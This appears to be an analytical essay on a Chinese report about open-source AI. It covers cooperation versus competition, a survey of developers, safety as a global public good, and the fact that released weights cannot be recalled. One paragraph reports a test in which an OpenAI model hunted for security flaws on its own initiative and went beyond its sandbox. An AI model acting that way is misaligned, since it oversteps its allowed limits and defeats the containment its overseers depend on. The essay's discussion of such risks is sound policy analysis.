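The drafters accept that competition has value, but they give three reasons why progress in AI can't come only from rich companies racing one another, spending ever more on data and computing and keeping the results secret.

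One reason is that spending the most doesn't guarantee a lead. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models performed well despite limited resources. Another is that different models face different obstacles. A model for mathematical reasoning may need a better library of formal rules, while others need a more efficient architecture or closer links between software and hardware, so companies have no single goal to race toward. The last reason is that AI benefits society only when people in ordinary industries use it and help to shape it. This blurs the boundary between developer and user, making it less clear who is competing with whom.

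DeepSeek's success is weak evidence for this. A smaller company caught up with larger ones, which is what competition is supposed to make possible. The argument about use is stronger, because no laboratory can know what every user needs. Wu and colleagues describe Gao Xuetian (高学田), an engineer who wanted to run Alibaba's Qwen1.5 on a local machine in 2024. The compressed version kept printing exclamation marks. Gao trained the model further, shared the result on ModelScope, and has since published 179 adapted models there, with over 7.2 million downloads.

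### From Nash to Kant

The drafters propose cooperation as an alternative to competition and divide it into three parts. Relationality (关联性) means that companies, governments and developers depend on one another and should consider this when making decisions. Consensus (共识性) means that they share some beliefs or interests, which cooperation can bring out. Recursion (递归性) means that each of them, having recognised this, decides whether to cooperate by putting itself in the others' place. The drafters describe recursion as a move from a "Nash equilibrium" to a "Kantian equilibrium".

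In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. In a Kantian equilibrium, an idea the economist John Roemer developed, each person takes the action they would want everyone to take. A game with two AI firms shows the difference. The numbers are invented and stand for each firm's gain.

| | Firm B shares its model | Firm B keeps its model secret |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A shares its model** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
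| **Firm A keeps its model secret** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

Suppose firm A takes firm B's choice as fixed. If B shares its model, A gets 4 by keeping its own secret and 3 by sharing. If B doesn't share, A gets 1 by keeping its model secret and 0 by sharing. Secrecy is better for A either way, and since B reasons the same way, both end up with 1. A Kantian firm would compare only the outcomes in which both firms make the same choice, so it would prefer 3 to 1 and share.

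Real firms probably seldom reason this way. A manager who shares while a rival keeps its secrets has to explain to shareholders why the firm gained nothing. Yet many companies publish their models, and self-interest can explain that too. According to *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models*, a University of Florida paper, owners open their models largely for long-term gains. Learning from outside developers who build on a model helps them improve the next version and attract more users.

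Alibaba's experience seems to fit this. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026, Liu Dayiheng (刘大一恒), who leads Alibaba's work on Qwen's language models, said that research around the world feeds back into the models, as Chen Lei (陈雷) reported in *全球开源领军者的“中国之约”* (2026). Alibaba also sells the cloud computing that customers use to run them. Suppose these benefits add 2 to a firm's gain whenever it shares. If the rival shares, the firm then gains 5 by sharing and 4 by not sharing. If the rival doesn't share, the firm gains 2 by sharing and 1 by not sharing. A selfish firm would therefore share without any Kantian reasoning.

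The motive matters because a company that shares for profit may stop when sharing is no longer profitable, for instance once its best model is well ahead of everyone else's. Some developers talk more like Kantians. Gao Xi (高熙), a research engineer at DeepSeek, said in Wuzhen that the company's real opponent was time, since a year's delay in AI could mean a year's delay in curing a disease. But the drafters also call for rules, organisations and ways of sharing the gains that would make cooperation worthwhile, so that it doesn't depend on goodwill alone.

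### The four freedoms

Open-source software grew out of the belief that people should be free to use, study, modify and redistribute programs. The drafters say cooperation was largely a by-product of these "four freedoms", whereas in open-source AI it should be the main aim. They argue that it is still too hard for anyone to exercise all four freedoms alone with large models, and that the freedoms by themselves don't do enough to drive innovation or bring AI into wider use.

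Thousands of programmers can write parts of an operating system, but the drafters think a model is too complex and opaque for people to write together that way. They therefore want platforms to supply computing power and tools so that anyone can at least get a model running.

Others think AI developers should keep to the older standard, the four freedoms. *Charting Strategic Directions for Global Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Osborne, 2025), a Linux Foundation report on a strategy forum, recommends AI licences that uphold them.

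Permission to study a model's weights protects people who have the computers to do it, though the drafters are right that it is of little use to anyone else. Under the Apache 2.0 licence, which Alibaba uses for many of its models, a university can keep using a Qwen model and pass on its own version even if Alibaba loses interest. Without such rights, cooperation lasts only as long as the owner wants it to. The drafters' looser standard also suits companies that publish weights but keep their training data private.

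### What Chinese developers think

The drafters also surveyed people who use open models in China. From 14 to 19 July 2025, they advertised a questionnaire on ModelScope's home page and in its developer groups, and received 1,136 valid responses. They believe it was the first survey of its kind.

In the report's text, 70% of respondents said they joined the open-source community because they believe AI should be open, and 43% because the community makes models easier to use. The most common reason for choosing an open model was lower cost (56%). Almost half had already seen at least a slight gain from their investment in open source.

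The respondents were less confident about safety. Over 70% saw each of the other five listed benefits, such as faster innovation, but only 61% said openness helps to improve safety, including those who said it "sometimes" does. The most common reason for choosing a closed model was better control of safety risks (43%), although 32% gave the same reason for choosing an open one. Asked what holds open-source AI back, 37% cited unknown safety risks and 23% cited the risk of breaking rules. The drafters conclude that people worry more about uncertain dangers than about clear rules.

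The sample was self-selected and came from a platform that Alibaba helped to found. People who had rejected open models were unlikely to see the questionnaire, so the 70% can't be generalized to all Chinese developers. The same bias makes the doubts about safety more striking, because they come from people who mostly like open models. Still, most respondents probably weren't security specialists, and a survey can't establish whether open models are more dangerous.

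The report's text and charts also differ in places. Support for the safety benefit is 63% in the chart, and the share choosing open models for easier deployment is 47% in the text but 48% in the chart. The text mentions nine reasons for choosing a type of model, while the chart lists ten. These discrepancies don't change the overall result.

### Safety as a global public good

The drafters propose to build safety into the open-source movement, with developers, platforms and users sharing the work. They point to measures that Chinese open-source communities already use, including rules of conduct, checks on the legality of models' content and third-party safety tests. They also want safety governance to develop as people use the models, much as in agile governance. These proposals draw on an idea from *AI Security as a Global Public Good* (人工智能安全作为全球公共产品), which Fu, Jia, Zhao and others released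 at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2024.

A stable climate is a public good because one person's use of it leaves no less for others, and nobody can be shut out of it. Fish in the open ocean fail the first condition, since a fish that one boat catches is gone, and a satellite network that can turn away people who don't pay fails the second. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) explains why markets may supply too little AI safety. The company that makes a system safer pays the whole cost, while everyone gets some of the benefit, so each company or country is tempted to wait for others to pay. The incentives are the same as in the game of the two firms, with safety research in place of models.

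Jia and Zhao are among the 16 co-authors of that paper, but Fu is not. It compares the 2024 report with three other international statements. By this account, Fu and his co-authors mainly want countries to share knowledge about governance and the ability to carry it out, and to learn from one another's policies. For example, a country that has worked out how to test medical chatbots could teach others without losing the skill.

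Blomquist and colleagues say the 2024 report covers governance broadly, with safety alongside reliability and fairness. They contrast it with a statement issued in Venice two months later by leading Chinese and Western scientists, who focused on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The scientists said these risks "could arrive at any time" and wanted countries to agree on emergency preparations. The 2025 report only briefly discusses frontier models, the most capable ones. Its drafters call for attention to how safety conditions change as developers open such models, and for narrowing the gaps in safety capability.

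Blomquist and colleagues warn that a government may refuse to share safety research with a rival if the research also makes models more capable. They suggest separating out work that can be shared more freely, such as methods for testing a model's robustness, and passing more sensitive findings through trusted intermediaries.

Fu told Cai and other reporters that international cooperation in the Asia-Pacific region doesn't require uniform supervision from above. He said countries should first build basic capabilities, to close the digital divide, and then use standard procedures to coordinate their safety standards and infrastructure. This makes sense for a region where some countries have hardly any AI industry, but it conflicts somewhat with the argument about public goods. If everyone is tempted to let others pay for safety, voluntary cooperation from below will probably produce too little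 of it, and somebody will have to secure binding commitments. One solution is for a country large enough to gain from safety research to pay for it regardless of what others do.

Calling safety a public good doesn't show that publishing models is good for safety. Once a company releases a model's weights, it can't stop anyone from using them, including criminals. A method for detecting dangerous behaviour is usually safe to publish, but a model that is good at breaking into computers may not be.

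### Released weights cannot be recalled

Liu, also of Alibaba, stated this objection in Wuzhen. A company can repair a closed model at any time because the model runs on the company's machines. An open model spreads quickly after release, and the company can't take it back if it turns out to have a flaw. It also lacks outside protection, such as a filter on the company's servers. Its safety depends on what it learned in training, and Liu said other developers can easily get around that training.

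He answered the objection by arguing that anyone can examine an open model, so safety researchers around the world can attack it to find weaknesses. He also argued that a mature open model can help an industry build stronger defences. Feng Wen (冯雯) of the Chinese AI company MiniMax added that businesses which adapt an open model to their own data also learn how to use it safely in their field.

Fu makes a similar argument about defence. Reporters asked him about a test in which an OpenAI model looked for security flaws on its own initiative and went beyond its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. He said the case exposed an imbalance between attackers and defenders, and that governments and companies should respond by strengthening the defenders and using AI to protect infrastructure. He thinks Chinese open models have already shown promise for this.

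Open models have advantages for defenders. A hospital could use one to check its software for flaws without sending the code to another company. But an attacker can download the same model, and needs to find only one flaw that the hospital hasn't fixed. Whether open models help defenders more than attackers depends largely on how fast organisations fix the flaws they find, and many are slow. Researchers who discover a flaw in the model itself can warn people, but they can't force attackers to install the corrected version.

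Irreversible release is also a problem for agile governance, which relies on regulators correcting their approach later. Regulators can give a chatbot's provider new duties or suspend the service, but no provider can withdraw published weights that turn out to be dangerous. The most important checks on a very capable open model therefore have to come before release.

### Who decides what is too dangerous to publish?

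The 2025 report sets no capability threshold above which a developer would have to keep a model closed or get permission to publish it. It also contains no exemption for open models and no rule on who must pay if one causes harm. In Cai's account of the interview, Fu didn't propose any of these either. He said safety must be part of a system at every stage, from data and training to deployment, with feedback from the public. That principle is sensible, but a company couldn't use it to decide whether to release a particular model. None of his listed articles has open models in its title.

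Liu is sceptical of grading models by capability, because an assessment may miss what a model could later do. A model that seems harmless in a test might become dangerous once someone trains it further or connects it to better tools. This is a good reason to test models with such additions and leave a margin for error, but not to abandon thresholds, since regulators would be even more likely to miss a dangerous model if nobody tested for one.

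A regulator could use the negative list in the expert draft AI law to stop a company from publishing a model that could help criminals break into networks.

Other provisions in version 1.0, which Fu may not have worked on, were plainly written for closed models. For example, a company that has published its weights can't cut off customers who seriously break the law. The fair-use rules sought in version 3.0, which does carry Fu's name, would protect open-source developers from some copyright claims but wouldn't affect what other people do with the finished model.

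Liability is also harder to assign for an open model. In Wuzhen, John Higgins, who heads an international association for AI governance, described a banker who was anxious about using open-source AI without knowing where its data came from or what risks it carried. Industries such as aviation have had decades to settle who is responsible when something fails. If a bank uses a model that one company trained and someone unknown modified, it may struggle to hold anyone responsible. A reasonable exemption could protect developers who test a model properly and publish its known risks, but leave those who ignore clear warnings liable.

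### Chinese policy in late 2026

By November 2026, Chinese officials were promoting open-source AI, and the official theme of the Wuzhen conference put "open source" first. Zhang Xinyi (张欣怡, 2026) reports in *乌镇Talk·开源青年说丨束骏亮：让AI从“临时工”变成“老师傅”* that the national internet regulator and the state news agency Xinhua led the creation of an open-source exhibition hall there. The regulator was thus promoting the models behind the chatbots whose output it reviews.

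Support for open models may extend to China's leader, Xi Jinping, who gave the keynote at the 2026 World AI Conference. The introduction to DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech describes the release of a new Kimi model as "seemingly coordinated" with the event. The 2025 report names the Kimi series among China's leading open models. The conference also coincided with the founding of a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

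Alibaba has gained from this climate. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, said in Wuzhen that the company had released more than 470 open Qwen models, with over 4 billion downloads, and that others had made more than 330,000 models from them. A strict rule on publishing weights would now affect a very large number of users in China and abroad.

For now, the Interim Measures may not cover a developer that only publishes weights, but anyone who turns those weights into a public chatbot in mainland China must comply. This division makes sense for harmful content, which a chatbot's provider can filter. It works less well for a model that someone can download and use privately to attack a network. Liu said in Wuzhen that limits on models alone can't remove the risks, and called for more laws, industry rules and infrastructure to deal with them.
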